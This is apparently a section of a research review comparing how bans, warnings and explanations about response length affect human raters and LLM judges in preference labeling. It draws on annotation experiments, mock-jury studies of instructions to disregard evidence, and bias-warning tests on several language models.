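A study that compared the MT-Bench ban with Yin and colleagues' warning would not show whether bans work better than warnings, because the two texts differ in several other ways:

- **Naming the feature.** The MT-Bench ban mentions length. Yin and colleagues' standard prompt tells the judge only to avoid "any potential bias", so the judge has to guess which biases matter. Naming length removes the guesswork but also draws attention to length.
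- **Giving a reason.** The MT-Bench ban has none, while the NVIDIA instructions explain why verbosity should rarely count. A reason may persuade raters, or give them something to disagree with.
- **Negative phrasing.** "Do not consider length" and "Consider only accuracy" both exclude length, but only the first mentions it.
- **Direction.** "Do not favour the longer response" leaves the rater free to favour the shorter one. The MT-Bench sentence forbids both.
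- **Place on the page.** The MT-Bench ban comes after the criteria and shortly before the format for the verdict. The NVIDIA rule comes after pages of definitions, by which time a human rater may be skimming.

These differences are hard to change one at a time. Adding "or the shorter one" to "Do not favour the longer response" changes only the direction. But "Treat long and short responses alike" is both symmetric and affirmative, so comparing it with the original wouldn't show which change mattered. Five differences with two settings each would give 32 combinations, though some are impossible because a sentence that doesn't mention length can't be one-sided about it.

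### One warning, clause by clause

Yin and colleagues tested their verbosity warning on pairs of answers to maths problems. It has four numbered rules, which contain seven separate instructions or claims:

| Rule | Content | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The main objective is "mathematical correctness" | Positive criterion |
| 2 | The judge should "be aware of VERBOSITY BIAS", which the rule defines | Bias warning |
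| 2 | A longer answer is "NOT necessarily more correct" | Irrelevance statement, weak form |
| 2 | A concise right answer beats a verbose wrong one | Positive criterion, applied to a conflict |
| 3 | Do not penalise an answer for being short | Prohibition |
| 3 | Do not favour an answer for showing more work or using more words | Prohibition |
| 4 | Consider only whether the final answer is correct | Positive criterion, narrowed |

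Both prohibitions protect the shorter answer, even though one is about short answers and the other about long ones. Nothing in the text stops a judge from penalising a long answer for its length.

The standard prompt, used as the comparison, already made correctness the main objective and told the judge to avoid bias, so the first rule adds little. The fourth rule is new and could be enough by itself to counter verbosity bias. A judge that checks only the final number would ignore the length of the working before it, even if the prompt never mentioned verbosity bias.

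Suppose, to use invented figures, that the whole text raised a judge's accuracy from 80% to 90%. Three explanations would fit that gain. Perhaps only the fourth rule mattered. Perhaps the warning, the irrelevance statement, the prohibitions and the criteria would each have been enough alone, so removing any one of them would leave accuracy at 90% and each would look useless. Or perhaps the prohibitions added 15 points and the warning took away 5.

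The same difficulty arises when a composite prompt seems to have no effect. Yin and colleagues' verbosity warning raised accuracy for one model and lowered it for two, in each case by about one point or less. Every clause may have had no effect on these problems, or a helpful clause may have cancelled out a harmful one.

To separate the effects of the four types, a researcher would need 16 versions of the instructions, with each type present in half of them. Testing them all on the 500 problems that Yin and colleagues used would take 8,000 verdicts per model. Yin and colleagues collected 10,500 verdicts for each of their methods, across three models and seven biases, so an experiment of this size is practical with models. It would be much more expensive with people, who should each see only one version.

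## What changes when human annotators' instructions change

No published experiment appears to have told some randomly chosen human raters not to judge by length, told others that length is irrelevant, and compared their preference labels. Nor does any seem to have compared either wording with instructions that don't mention length. In *Blind Spots and Biases*, Gautam and Srinath (2024) warn that poorly designed instructions can prime crowdworkers towards a bias, but their paper is a review and doesn't test any wording.

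An experiment that varies rater instructions wouldn't need new methods. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) describes one in which crowdworkers marked the important words in the same texts under several different instructions. Evidence on length bias has to come from other tasks, where researchers changed a question, a rule or a checklist and compared the resulting labels.

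### One new question about the same pairs

The experiment closest to this question, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), changed a single sentence of the instructions. Participants compared pairs of short paths through a simple driving game. In the game, a van loses a point or two for each move, gains a point for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination, and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Participants learned these rules before they compared any paths.

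Two sensible ways to compare the paths are to count the points each van has earned so far and to work out the best final score it can still reach. A van that turns away from the destination to pick up a coin may be ahead on points after three moves but have a lower best possible final score.

The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" A second group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which should favour points earned so far. A third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which should favour the best final score. Nothing else differed. Each group had nine people, and each person judged 50 pairs.

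The second group's choices matched the points-so-far rule 65.2% of the time, against 54.8% in the control group, a statistically significant difference. The third group's choices matched the final-score rule 68.7% of the time, against 69.9% in the control group, so the third group's question had no detectable effect. People in the control group already leaned towards the final score, and following that question mostly meant choosing as people would have anyway.

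The significant result is weaker than it looks, because the tests treat all the choices as independent when they came from nine people per group. If choices by the same person have a correlation of even 0.05, the 95% confidence interval around the 10-point difference runs from just below zero to about 22 points. The participants were also unusually careful, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recruited 60 people and removed 33 who failed a comprehension test or preferred a path that hit a sheep.

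The second group did not fully adopt the new criterion either. Its members were asked about immediate outcomes but still gave some weight to where the van ended up. A rater told to "choose the more accurate response" could likewise still give some weight to length.

A follow-up experiment shows how a change of wording can have an unintended effect. The researchers added tunnels that send the van to a random place, so that a good decision can turn out badly. They then added three words to the control question, making it "Which path do you prefer to start with?", to draw attention to the outcome, meaning the points earned and the van's final position. Choices moved significantly towards judging the quality of the decision, and not significantly towards judging the outcome. With ten people per group and several tests, this could be chance. But the researchers had thought hard about their questions,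 and had voted on which ones to use in the first experiment. Designers who write an instruction about length usually have less evidence or discussion to guide their wording.

All these questions are closest to positive criteria. None is a prohibition or an irrelevance statement.

### Rules with practice and feedback

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried training people to follow one of the two rules. Participants learned to calculate the score for their rule, studied a worked example and practised on 12 pairs with feedback. Halfway through the practice, they read about what not to do. For example, those learning to count the points earned so far read that they should not choose a path because the van "might achieve a higher score in the future". In the main task, the question for every pair named the score they had learned.

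The table gives the percentage of choices that matched each rule, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

| Change | Points so far | Best final score |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |
| Training and question | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training in one game, choices in another | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |

Training moved choices towards the points-so-far rule by about 22 points, twice as far as the question alone did. This difference is large enough to remain after allowing for repeated choices by the same people. But the training combined a prohibition with a positive criterion, a worked example and feedback, so we can't tell what the prohibition contributed.

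Participants rated how much they agreed with the rule they were trained on, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for the final-score rule but only 4.2 for the points-so-far rule, yet both groups followed their rule about 75% of the time. So people can apply a rule they only partly agree with, at least for 50 choices after training. This is mildly encouraging for prohibitions, since raters can obey them without agreeing with them.

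When people applied a rule to a new game, how easy the rule was to use seems to have mattered more than how much they agreed with it. The points-so-far rule transferred well from the driving game to a spaceship game. The final-score rule did not transfer at all, although people agreed with it more (6.6 against 4.8). With the final-score rule, people also found it harder to focus and felt less able to work out the score. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue was a cause, and note that the control group already followed the final-score rule fairly closely, which left less room for improvement.

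If how easy a rule is to follow matters for length too, a simple rule such as "if the responses are otherwise equal, choose the shorter" should work better on new topics than "do not let length affect your judgement". The second rule is harder to follow because a rater has to imagine how the response would have seemed at a different length. This is a guess based on a driving game, where every pair has an exact answer under each rule.

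When annotators followed a rule more closely, models did not always learn better from their labels. People trained to count the points earned so far followed that rule much better than the control group, but a reward function learned from their choices led to worse driving. The researchers attributed this to a technical difficulty in recovering rewards from that kind of preference.

Information on the screen can also change choices without any instruction to use it. In another experiment, with about 40 people per group, the team displayed a score beside each path. The share of choices that matched the points-so-far rule rose from 48.6% to 75.3%. By analogy, a word count beside each response might make raters pay more attention to length, even if the instructions never mention length.

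### Raters who looked for errors and trusted the tone

Designers often hope that a positive criterion such as accuracy will make raters less easily swayed by style. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied crowdworkers who were explicitly told to look for factual errors. The researchers had five language models answer requests in a normal, cautious or authoritative tone, but didn't tell the workers about the tones. The workers marked each response for seven kinds of error and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a subset of the responses themselves.

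| Tone | Workers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers were wrong about which responses had more errors. They found errors three times as often in cautious responses as in authoritative ones, while the researchers found errors half as often in cautious responses as in authoritative ones. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their marks could be biased, but the bias would have to be very large to explain the whole reversal. Cautious responses also tended to be shorter, which left less room for errors.

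The instruction to check facts did not remove the influence of tone. It may have reduced that influence, but every worker who looked for errors had the same instruction, so there is no group to compare them with.

The workers may not have followed the instruction. They earned £0.60 per pair, and the median worker made more than £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes per pair. In that time they had to read a request and two responses, answer 14 questions about errors and give two quality scores. Few could also have looked up many facts, however the instruction was worded.

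The workers also had trouble assessing each kind of error separately, as the instructions told them to. The instructions explained that correct but irrelevant information should not be marked as a factual error. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers a response that a model had written for a different request. The workers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it down for factual errors and self-contradiction, which had nothing to do with the mismatch. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers form a quick impression of a response and let it influence every other judgement.

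Looking for errors may also change what people value. A second group of workers scored the responses for quality without seeing the list of errors. For almost every kind of error, the marked errors correlated more strongly with the scores of workers who had used the list than with the second group's scores. Hosking and colleagues call this priming. Part of it may have a simpler cause, because they compared each worker's error marks with that worker's own scores in the first group, but with someone else's scores in the second. If a worker wrongly thinks a response repeats itself, only that worker's score will suffer.

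The list may have had a small effect on the average scores, though the differences are small enough to be chance. Without the list, workers rated the model Falcon 40B slightly above MPT 30B, 3.79 to 3.76. With it, MPT 30B led 3.77 to 3.66 and had fewer errors of six of the seven kinds. If the effect is real, NVIDIA's separate verbosity scale could have a similar one.

Instructions can also warn raters about bias. Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju (2019), in *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, studied such reminders with crowdworkers who judged opinionated statements, as well as social projection, in which workers predict how other people would judge. They wanted to reduce bias from the workers' own opinions, which they measured in a related short paper, *LimitBias!*, by comparing workers' opinions on a topic with their labels. A reminder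 about length may be less effective, because people usually know what they think about a political topic but few know how much they like long answers.

### Guidelines with tools, and a stray word

Hosking and colleagues' workers could have skipped the fact-checking, but *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) made it compulsory in one part of a study of how annotation affects reward models. The same annotators labelled three sets of pairs. For the first, they saw only the conversation and the two responses. For the second, they also saw a task description, a list of desirable qualities and a guideline for each pair, all drafted by a language model. For the third, they followed a full protocol that required a search engine for factual questions and allowed help from other language models.

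The starting reward model averaged 71.0 on a group of benchmarks. It gained 0.4 points with the first set of labels, 1.1 with the second and 3.2 with the third. The guidelines and descriptions seem to account for the 0.7-point difference between the first two gains. But reward models trained on the three sets before any of this annotation already differed by up to 0.6 points. The annotators could also have applied what they learned from one set to another.

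The larger gain of 2.1 points came with the full protocol. This fits the suspicion that Hosking and colleagues' workers needed time and tools more than clearer wording. But Liu and colleagues changed many things at once and measured the overall accuracy of reward models rather than length bias.

A single word in a guideline can affect a dataset. Hansen and Søgaard (2021), in *Guideline Bias in Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues*, examined conversations in which trained people played the part of an automated assistant and asked users about their preferences. The guidelines for one dataset used the word "like" often, and so did the conversations. The performance of a model trained on them fell by 5.3 percentage points when the researchers replaced "like" with a phrase that meant the same. It fell by 13.2 points on data from elsewhere, though such data would differ in other ways too. In a second dataset,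 the order of the instructions affected the conversations.

The annotators in these datasets wrote text, which makes it easy to borrow words from the instructions. Raters only choose between finished responses, so they can't repeat a guideline's words in the same way. But the people who wrote the guidelines probably didn't mean to teach annotators to use "like", and designers could just as easily overlook a loaded word such as "thorough" in rating instructions.

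### From these tasks to length

The driving game makes it likely that wording can change human preference labels, but we can't estimate from it how much a sentence about length would change them. The 10-point shift came from replacing the entire question. A ban on considering length would add one line to a page of otherwise unchanged criteria, so its average effect could be much smaller, though the effect could be larger on close pairs like the two egg answers.

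Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, because an instruction about length also calls raters' attention to length. Draws, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in the *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop*, offer a checklist for designers of crowdsourcing tasks that includes the question of whether some piece of information stands out enough to sway workers.

Raters may favor length in some responses and penalize it in others. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length up to a point, then fell as responses became repetitive. An instruction that made raters pay less attention to length could therefore lower the scores of moderately long responses and raise those of very long ones.

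Raters may also disagree about what "length" covers. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Told to ignore length, one rater might ignore padding but still give credit for extra detail, while another might ignore both. Each could be consistent, so showing them the same pairs twice would not reveal the disagreement, but asking them to explain a few choices might.

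### Remembering the instruction

In the driving game, the question appeared with every pair, so participants did not have to remember it, and nobody judged more than 50 pairs in the main task. Many human raters read a long page of instructions once and then judge hundreds of pairs. None of these experiments measured whether an instruction still has an effect by then. Training does not guarantee that raters will keep following an instruction. Among the ten people who learned the final-score rule, those who followed it best during practice were no more likely to follow it later, although ten people are too few to establish much.

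Ordinary attention checks don't show whether raters have read the instructions. Hosking and colleagues' workers scored the mismatched response lower than its partner more than 97% of the time, so they read the responses well enough to notice when one was off topic. But they could have done that without reading the instructions. A better check would be to ask raters, after their 300th pair, to recall the instructions about length.

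Researchers could also track where raters look. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) describes a way to record how people move between a prompt and two responses while deciding which response is more helpful. If the instructions were on the same screen, the method could show whether raters look back at them.

Raters who forget or skip the instructions may also be the ones most influenced by length. The checklist by Draws and colleagues includes satisficing, which means doing only the minimum a task requires. A rater who skims can see which response is longer without reading either properly. If the same people also skim the instructions, a sentence about length will mostly reach careful raters, who need it least. Strict filters like the one in the driving game would then reduce length bias by removing careless raters, whatever the instructions said.

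The wording of instructions is most likely to change labels on close calls, where labels are also least reliable. In the repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on the strong ones. Discarding slight preferences removes a lot of noise, but probably also many labels that an instruction about length could have improved.

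Developers could print the instruction beside every pair so that raters would not need to remember it, but raters would then see the word "length" hundreds of times a day.

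## Bans and reasons in jury research, and what they suggest for raters

When jurors hear something that the rules of evidence exclude, the judge usually tells them to disregard it. The judge may give no reason, explain that the police obtained the evidence illegally, or say that it is unreliable. Any order to disregard evidence is a prohibition, but calling the evidence unreliable also makes a claim about its value, much like telling raters that length carries no information about quality. Psychologists have compared such wordings for decades using mock jurors, who read or hear about an invented trial and then give a verdict. These experiments are the closest tested parallel to comparing a prohibition with an irrelevance statement for raters.

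### A confession that jurors should ignore

In 1997, Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers gave 81 mock jurors, all psychology students, one of four versions of a murder trial. The control version contained only weak circumstantial evidence. The other three added a recording of the defendant confessing, taken from a wiretap in an unrelated case. The judge admitted the recording in one version, excluded it as illegally obtained in another, and excluded it as unreliable in the third.

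Hougham (2011), in *Judicial Instructions and the Juror's Ability to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, reports that 24% of students convicted the defendant both in the control version and when they learned that a recording was unreliable. Students convicted more often when the judge excluded the same recording as illegal. They also leaned further towards guilt as they read the later evidence, although they didn't afterwards name the recording as an influence.

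The matching figures of 24% are imprecise. Each group had about 20 students, so 24% is only about five people, and the true rates could differ by some 25 percentage points in either direction. The experiment is evidence that calling the recording unreliable worked better than calling it illegal, but it can't show that the students ignored the confession completely.

The study also does not compare a prohibition with a statement that the evidence is irrelevant. The judge told both groups to disregard the recording and changed only the reason, so no group heard that the recording was unreliable without also being told to ignore it. In rater instructions about length, the equivalent would be to compare "Do not let length affect your judgement, because it carries no information about quality" with the same ban and a different reason.

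Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, pooled 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and instructions to disregard it did not fully remove the effect. Jurors may comply better if the judge explains why they should disregard the evidence. But Hougham notes that the result for explaining that the evidence is unreliable came from only three studies.

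In *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*, Sklansky concludes that instructions to disregard evidence probably work, but imperfectly, and that the many lawyers who believe they are useless are too pessimistic. Sklansky reviewed 33 published studies of mock jurors. Jurors followed the instruction in some studies and ignored it in others, and in a few it backfired. Sklansky's conclusion is compatible with the pooled result, since an instruction can reduce an effect without eliminating it.

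### When a reason adds nothing

Kerri Pickel reported a less encouraging result in a 1995 paper subtitled "A Legal Explanation Does Not Help". Mock jurors heard a theft trial that included either hearsay (a second-hand report of what someone said) or a mention of the defendant's earlier conviction. According to Sklansky's summary, they disregarded the hearsay whether or not the judge explained the law. They disregarded the earlier conviction when the judge only told them to, but not when the judge added a legal explanation.

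Most people can see why a second-hand report might be wrong, so jurors may have needed no explanation to discount it. An earlier conviction seems relevant to many people, and a legal rule against using it doesn't make it seem less relevant. But Pickel tested the two kinds of evidence in separate experiments, so something else that varied between them may explain the difference.

Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024), in *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, ran a larger series of experiments with 1,432 people in the United States. Participants listened to a five-minute account of a case in which an employee was accused of stealing $5,200 from a safe, with six pieces of evidence on each side. Some also heard about a wiretap in which the defendant admitted the theft. The percentages below are calculated from the odds they report.

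| Version of the trial | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|
| No wiretap | 56% |
| Wiretap, no instruction | 94% |
| Wiretap, with a bare order to disregard it | 82% |
| Wiretap, with an explanation that it violated the defendant's constitutional rights | 83% |
| Wiretap, with a request to make an effort because ignoring it is difficult | 75% |
| Wiretap, with a bonus for matching the majority who had not heard it | 75% |

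The bare order removed about a third of the wiretap's effect, and the request for effort removed about half. These estimates are slightly unreliable because the researchers recruited the people who received instructions later than the people who didn't. But they assigned people at random among the four instructions, and the legal explanation did no better than the bare order. With about 88 people per group, a real difference of ten points between those two, in either direction, is still possible. The advantage of the request for effort over the bare order could also be due to chance.

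The bonus is harder to interpret. It paid 50 cents to anyone whose verdict matched the majority verdict among people who had never heard the wiretap. But 56% of those people had voted guilty, so a participant who predicted the majority correctly would have voted guilty too. The 75% therefore doesn't show that people tried to ignore the wiretap and failed.

None of the four instructions called the wiretap unreliable, so these results don't contradict Kassin and Sommers. The results suggest that a reason has little effect if it leaves people believing the evidence is true. "Our guidelines exclude length, for consistency with earlier projects" would be a reason of this kind, because a rater could accept it and still think longer answers are usually better.

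Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, tested a reason closer to telling jurors that the evidence is irrelevant. In a trial over a shooting in a bar fight, jurors learned of the defendant's earlier conviction, and the judge told some of them that the law treats old convictions as less relevant than recent ones. This explanation had no significant effect by itself, and jurors who received it acquitted slightly less often, the opposite of the intended effect.

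There may have been no bias for the explanation to remove. In a second experiment with the same trial, 44.7% of jurors who heard about the earlier conviction without any objection voted to convict, compared with 43.5% of those who never heard about it. Engel and colleagues also tried several versions of an earlier conviction and found that none made guilty verdicts significantly more likely. A study of length instructions could have the same problem if its raters weren't already biased towards length.

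Sandberg and colleagues then combined the explanation with three other measures. Jurors promised in advance to disregard inadmissible evidence, advised future jurors on how to do so, and heard the defence lawyer question why the prosecution had mentioned the conviction. With all four measures, 37.2% of jurors convicted, compared with 46.5% after a standard instruction. The difference was significant only in a one-tailed test, which counts evidence only in the direction the researchers predicted.

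Jurors don't always disregard evidence when told to, even when they have good reason to doubt it. In another 1997 experiment on Sklansky's list, by Kassin and Holly Sukel, jurors violated an instruction to disregard a coerced confession, even though people sometimes confess falsely under pressure.

### Selective compliance and reactance

Kassin and Sommers attributed their result to selective compliance. In their view, jurors care more about reaching a just verdict than about obeying the rules of evidence, so they discard evidence they think is worthless and keep evidence they think is true, whatever the judge says.

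A rater who wants to pick the better response could behave the same way, using length for as long as they believe it is a sign of quality. A ban doesn't change that belief, but an irrelevance statement such as "Length carries no information about quality" could. If selective compliance is the whole explanation, the statement should work about as well without a ban as with one.

People can also comply selectively because they like the conclusion the evidence supports. In a simulated trial for robbery and murder, Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan (1981) found in *Inadmissible Evidence and Juror Verdicts* that jurors disregarded inadmissible evidence against the defendant but not inadmissible evidence in the defendant's favour. The result was the same whether the judge stressed the defendant's rights or the importance of an accurate verdict. A rater might likewise obey a ban on rewarding length when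 a long answer is dull, but forget it when the extra detail is enjoyable.

Reactance theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966, offers a different reason for disobedience. When people lose a freedom they value, they want it more and may try to take it back. In a 1977 experiment by Sharon Wolf and David Montgomery, jurors ignored inadmissible testimony after a mild ruling but used it after a strong admonition. In a later civil case, a strong admonition made jurors more confident in the plaintiff's case but did not change who won.

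If raters react in this way, a forceful ban such as "You must never consider length" should work less well than a mild one. An irrelevance statement should provoke less resistance because it doesn't give an order. But reactance is probably weaker in raters than in jurors, because raters have agreed to apply someone else's guidelines for pay and few are likely to value the freedom to reward long answers. Reactance could matter more when raters are asked which answer they personally prefer, since a ban on considering length then interferes with their own taste.

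### Ironic rebound and mental correction

Daniel Wegner's theory of ironic processes would explain why people can fail to obey a ban even when they try. In this theory, suppressing a thought takes two mental processes: an effortful search for something else to think about, and a nearly automatic check for whether the unwanted thought has returned. When a person is tired, distracted or short of time, the search weakens while the check continues, and this brings the unwanted thought to mind.

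In the best-known demonstration, Wegner and colleagues asked people to try not to think of a white bear for five minutes, and to ring a bell whenever they thought of it. When these people were then free to think of the bear, they thought of it more and more often as the period went on, whereas the thoughts became less frequent during every other period of the experiment. This delayed effect is called rebound.

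The theory predicts that a ban on considering length will do most harm when raters are rushed. It also predicts that raters who move from a project with a ban to one without might be more influenced by length than raters who never had a ban, though no annotation study seems to have checked this. An irrelevance statement also mentions length but doesn't ask raters to suppress a thought, and a positive criterion avoids the problem entirely.

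The white bear is an imperfect comparison, though, because raters can notice length as long as they don't give credit for it. Someone can know that an answer has 600 words while checking whether it is correct.

Mentioning length could also draw attention to it in a simpler way. In *Beyond Instructions to Disregard*, Wilson, Spellman and York (2014) found that jurors gave incriminating testimony more weight after a lawyer's objection but less after a random interruption. The researchers infer that jurors see the lawyer is worried about the testimony and conclude that it must be important. Raters could likewise conclude that length is important from any sentence about it, whether that sentence is a ban on considering length or a statement that length is irrelevant.

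Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke described in 1994 what people need to correct a biased judgement. They must be aware of the unwanted influence, be motivated to remove it, and know which way and how far it pushed them. They must also have enough control over their judgement to adjust it by the right amount.

On this account, a ban on considering length requires raters to correct for its influence without most of the information they need to do so, and raters paid per pair have little reason to try. A statement that length is irrelevant doesn't give them that information either, but it may make correction unnecessary if they stop treating length as a sign of quality before they form a judgement.

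People who try to correct a bias can overcorrect. In *On the Many Impacts of Inadmissible Testimony*, Sommers and Kassin (2001) found that jurors with a high need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy thinking hard, were more selective about which instructions to follow and sometimes overcorrected. This complicates hiring for developers, who might otherwise want such people as raters.

Engel and colleagues also found possible overcorrection. Hearing about the defendant's earlier conviction did not make jurors significantly more likely to convict. But when the judge asked them to try not to let it bias them, about 40% voted guilty, compared with 56% of those who never heard about it. The difference was no longer significant after the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons they made. If the difference is real, jurors who were not biased against the defendant corrected for bias anyway.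 Raters with no length bias could do the same after reading a warning about it.

### How a rater differs from a juror

A juror told to disregard a recorded confession knows exactly what to leave out, because the confession is a single, dramatic piece of evidence. Raters, by contrast, take in an answer's length as they read, and it can make the answer seem thorough without their ever thinking about length. They may therefore be unaware of its influence, and awareness is the one condition for correction that jurors nearly always meet.

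In other respects, length should be easier to ignore. In *Jurors' Responses to Unusual Inadmissible Evidence*, Pickel, Karam and Warner (2009) found that jurors ignored inadmissible evidence when it was neutral but not when it was unusual, and length is an ordinary feature of a chatbot's answer. Length bias is also likely to be smaller than the effect of the wiretap, which raised guilty verdicts from 56% to 94%. Few raters could favour longer answers that strongly without choosing many obviously worse ones.

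Another difference is that raters read their instructions before they see any responses, while a judge usually has to ask jurors to undo an impression they have already formed. Even an early warning may not be enough, though. Hougham describes a 1992 experiment by Yaacov Schul in which people read eight pieces of information about a fictional person and later had to ignore some of them. People warned at the start did slightly worse than those who got no warning. The warning helped only when people were reminded of it midway through the reading. This suggests repeating the instruction to raters during the task.

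Jurors in these experiments gave one verdict, usually without discussing it. Raters also tend to work alone, which may make instructions less effective. In one of the studies Sklansky lists, an instruction to disregard police testimony appeared to work completely for jurors who deliberated together but only partly for those who did not. Unlike these jurors, raters give hundreds of judgments, and experiments with a single verdict can't show whether raters would get better at ignoring length with practice or stop trying.

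The largest difference is that an irrelevance statement about length may be false. Kassin and Sommers's students could not check the quality of a recording in an invented trial. When the judge called it unreliable, they learned something new about the evidence, so ignoring the recording was sensible and lost them nothing useful. Raters can read both responses and see whether the longer one is usually better, as it was in *JudgmentBench*. If they ignore length, they may lose a useful clue.

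A more modest reason might work better, such as one that makes raters suspicious of length without calling it worthless. Steven Fein and colleagues tried something similar with jurors in 1997. The defence lawyer accused the prosecution of deliberately asking a question that would bring out inadmissible hearsay, and the judge warned that such evidence is sometimes an attempt to manipulate the jury. These jurors' verdicts resembled those of jurors who had not heard the hearsay. An instruction page could say that models sometimes pad their answers because earlier raters rewarded length, which would give raters a reason to ask what the extra words contribute. However, raters might also begin to distrust every long answer, including those that need the space.

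The jury research weakly supports the idea that giving raters a believable reason to discount length will work better than a ban alone. The most relevant result comes from one small experiment, in which the judge gave the reason and the ban together. Later studies mostly tested legal reasons, or evidence that had no effect on jurors in the first place. These findings can't be used to predict how many points an instruction would take off a length bias, and they don't justify telling raters that length is uninformative when it isn't.

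Researchers can sometimes make the statement true. They could add empty elaboration to answers at random, as Xu and colleagues did, and tell one group of raters, "We lengthened some of these answers at random, so you can't judge quality by length." Like the students who heard that the recording was unreliable, these raters would have a good reason to believe the statement.

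## How model raters respond to instructions about bias

Instructions are much cheaper to test on models than on jurors, but nobody appears to have compared the preference labels of models told not to consider length with those of models told that length is irrelevant. Most tests use longer instructions that combine several kinds of sentence.

### Warnings about length and about invented citations

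Yin and colleagues tested their bias warnings on Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 26B. Each model judged 500 items for each of seven biases. For verbosity bias, the items were answers to school maths problems. For authority bias, they took questions that people often get wrong, had another model add invented citations to the wrong answer, and made the right answer sound more casual. One question was what happens if you leave a phone charging past 100%. The right answer is that nothing in particular happens, and the wrong one cites a made-up 2021 paper as evidence that the phone dies.

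The warning that named the bias was compared with the standard prompt, which already told the models to be objective. In self-critique, a separate method, each model analysed its own verdict for the bias and then judged again. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Bias | Model | Standard prompt | Named warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0 | 95.2 | 98.6 |
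| Verbosity | gpt-oss-120b | 95.0 | 94.4 | 95.8 |
| Verbosity | Gemma 4 26B | 76.4 | 75.4 | 91.6 |
| Authority | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 |
| Authority | gpt-oss-120b | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| Authority | Gemma 4 26B | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 |

With the authority warning, the three models gave 59, 58 and 119 more correct verdicts out of 500, while the verbosity warning changed each total by no more than six. Claude and gpt-oss had little room to improve on the verbosity items, but Gemma got 118 of them wrong under the standard prompt, and self-critique reduced that to 42.

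Yin and colleagues suggest that warnings suit biases that a designer can predict from the format of the task, while self-critique suits biases that depend on content. This could explain why one warning worked and the other failed, but they give verbosity as an example of both kinds of bias.

The difference may come from the questions instead. Telling a model that length is a poor clue doesn't help it with the sum, because it either can do the sum without that clue or can't do it at all. But a model may be able to answer the phone question correctly and still treat the citation as evidence against that answer. The authority warning gave a reason to discount that evidence by saying that citations can be fake, just as Kassin and Sommers's judge gave jurors a reason to discount a recording by calling it unreliable.

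Results for two other biases fit this explanation. The formatting items were also maths problems, and the formatting warning lowered accuracy by less than a point for each of the three models. The items on confident phrasing came from the same set of questions as the authority items, and the warning about confident phrasing raised accuracy by 3.6 points for both gpt-oss and Gemma, while Claude stayed at 99%. So warnings helped with factual questions and not with maths, regardless of the bias they were about. Researchers could separate the two explanations by padding the wrong answers about phones and adding invented citations to the wrong maths answers.

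If the type of question explains the verbosity result, that result is weak evidence about ordinary preference labels. Neither of the two answers about boiling an egg contains a mistake, so a model might rely on length to judge them even if it never does so in maths.

The authority result has limits too. The answer with citations was always wrong, so a model could have scored 100% by rejecting every answer with citations. Yin and colleagues also don't report accuracy on the same questions without the invented citations, so Gemma may have gotten some of them wrong anyway. Each warning also combined several elements, so it's unclear which one helped.

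The warning about position included the true statement that a response's position carries no information about its quality. Yin and colleagues measured how often each model gave the same verdict after they swapped the two responses. With the warning, consistency rose from 80.0% to 83.9% for gpt-oss and from 83.7% to 86.4% for Gemma, but fell from 87.4% to 85.6% for Claude. This statement did not reliably remove the bias, even as part of a longer warning.

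### A second look at the verdict

When Yin and colleagues had Claude critique its own verdicts, most of the accuracy gain on the verbosity items depended on describing the bias. Accuracy was 94.0% without a critique and 94.8% when the prompt asked Claude to look for "any systematic bias" without naming one. It was 97.8% when the prompt defined all seven biases without saying which one applied, and 98.6% when it named verbosity bias. This helps to rule out the possibility that self-critique improves verdicts on maths problems simply because the model looks at the sum again. Yin and colleagues conclude that a general critique is nearly as good as a specific one, which was true for most of the seven biases but not for verbosity.

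Warning Claude about verbosity bias helped far more after the verdict than before it. This may be because the judge could write only the label of the better answer, while the critic had to reason step by step in writing. Soumik found that requiring step-by-step analysis before the verdict raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human verdicts by 7.3 points, although that prompt didn't target length. A researcher could test this explanation by giving the verbosity warning to a judge that has to write out its reasoning first.

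For authority bias, the warning worked better than self-critique. Claude made 106 errors on these items under the standard prompt. The warning corrected 62 of them and, judging by the overall accuracy, introduced about three new ones. Self-critique corrected 28. One question asked what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism had confirmed. In its critique, Claude noted that the paper was fraudulent but concluded that the verdict was unbiased because the wrong answer addressed the question more directly.

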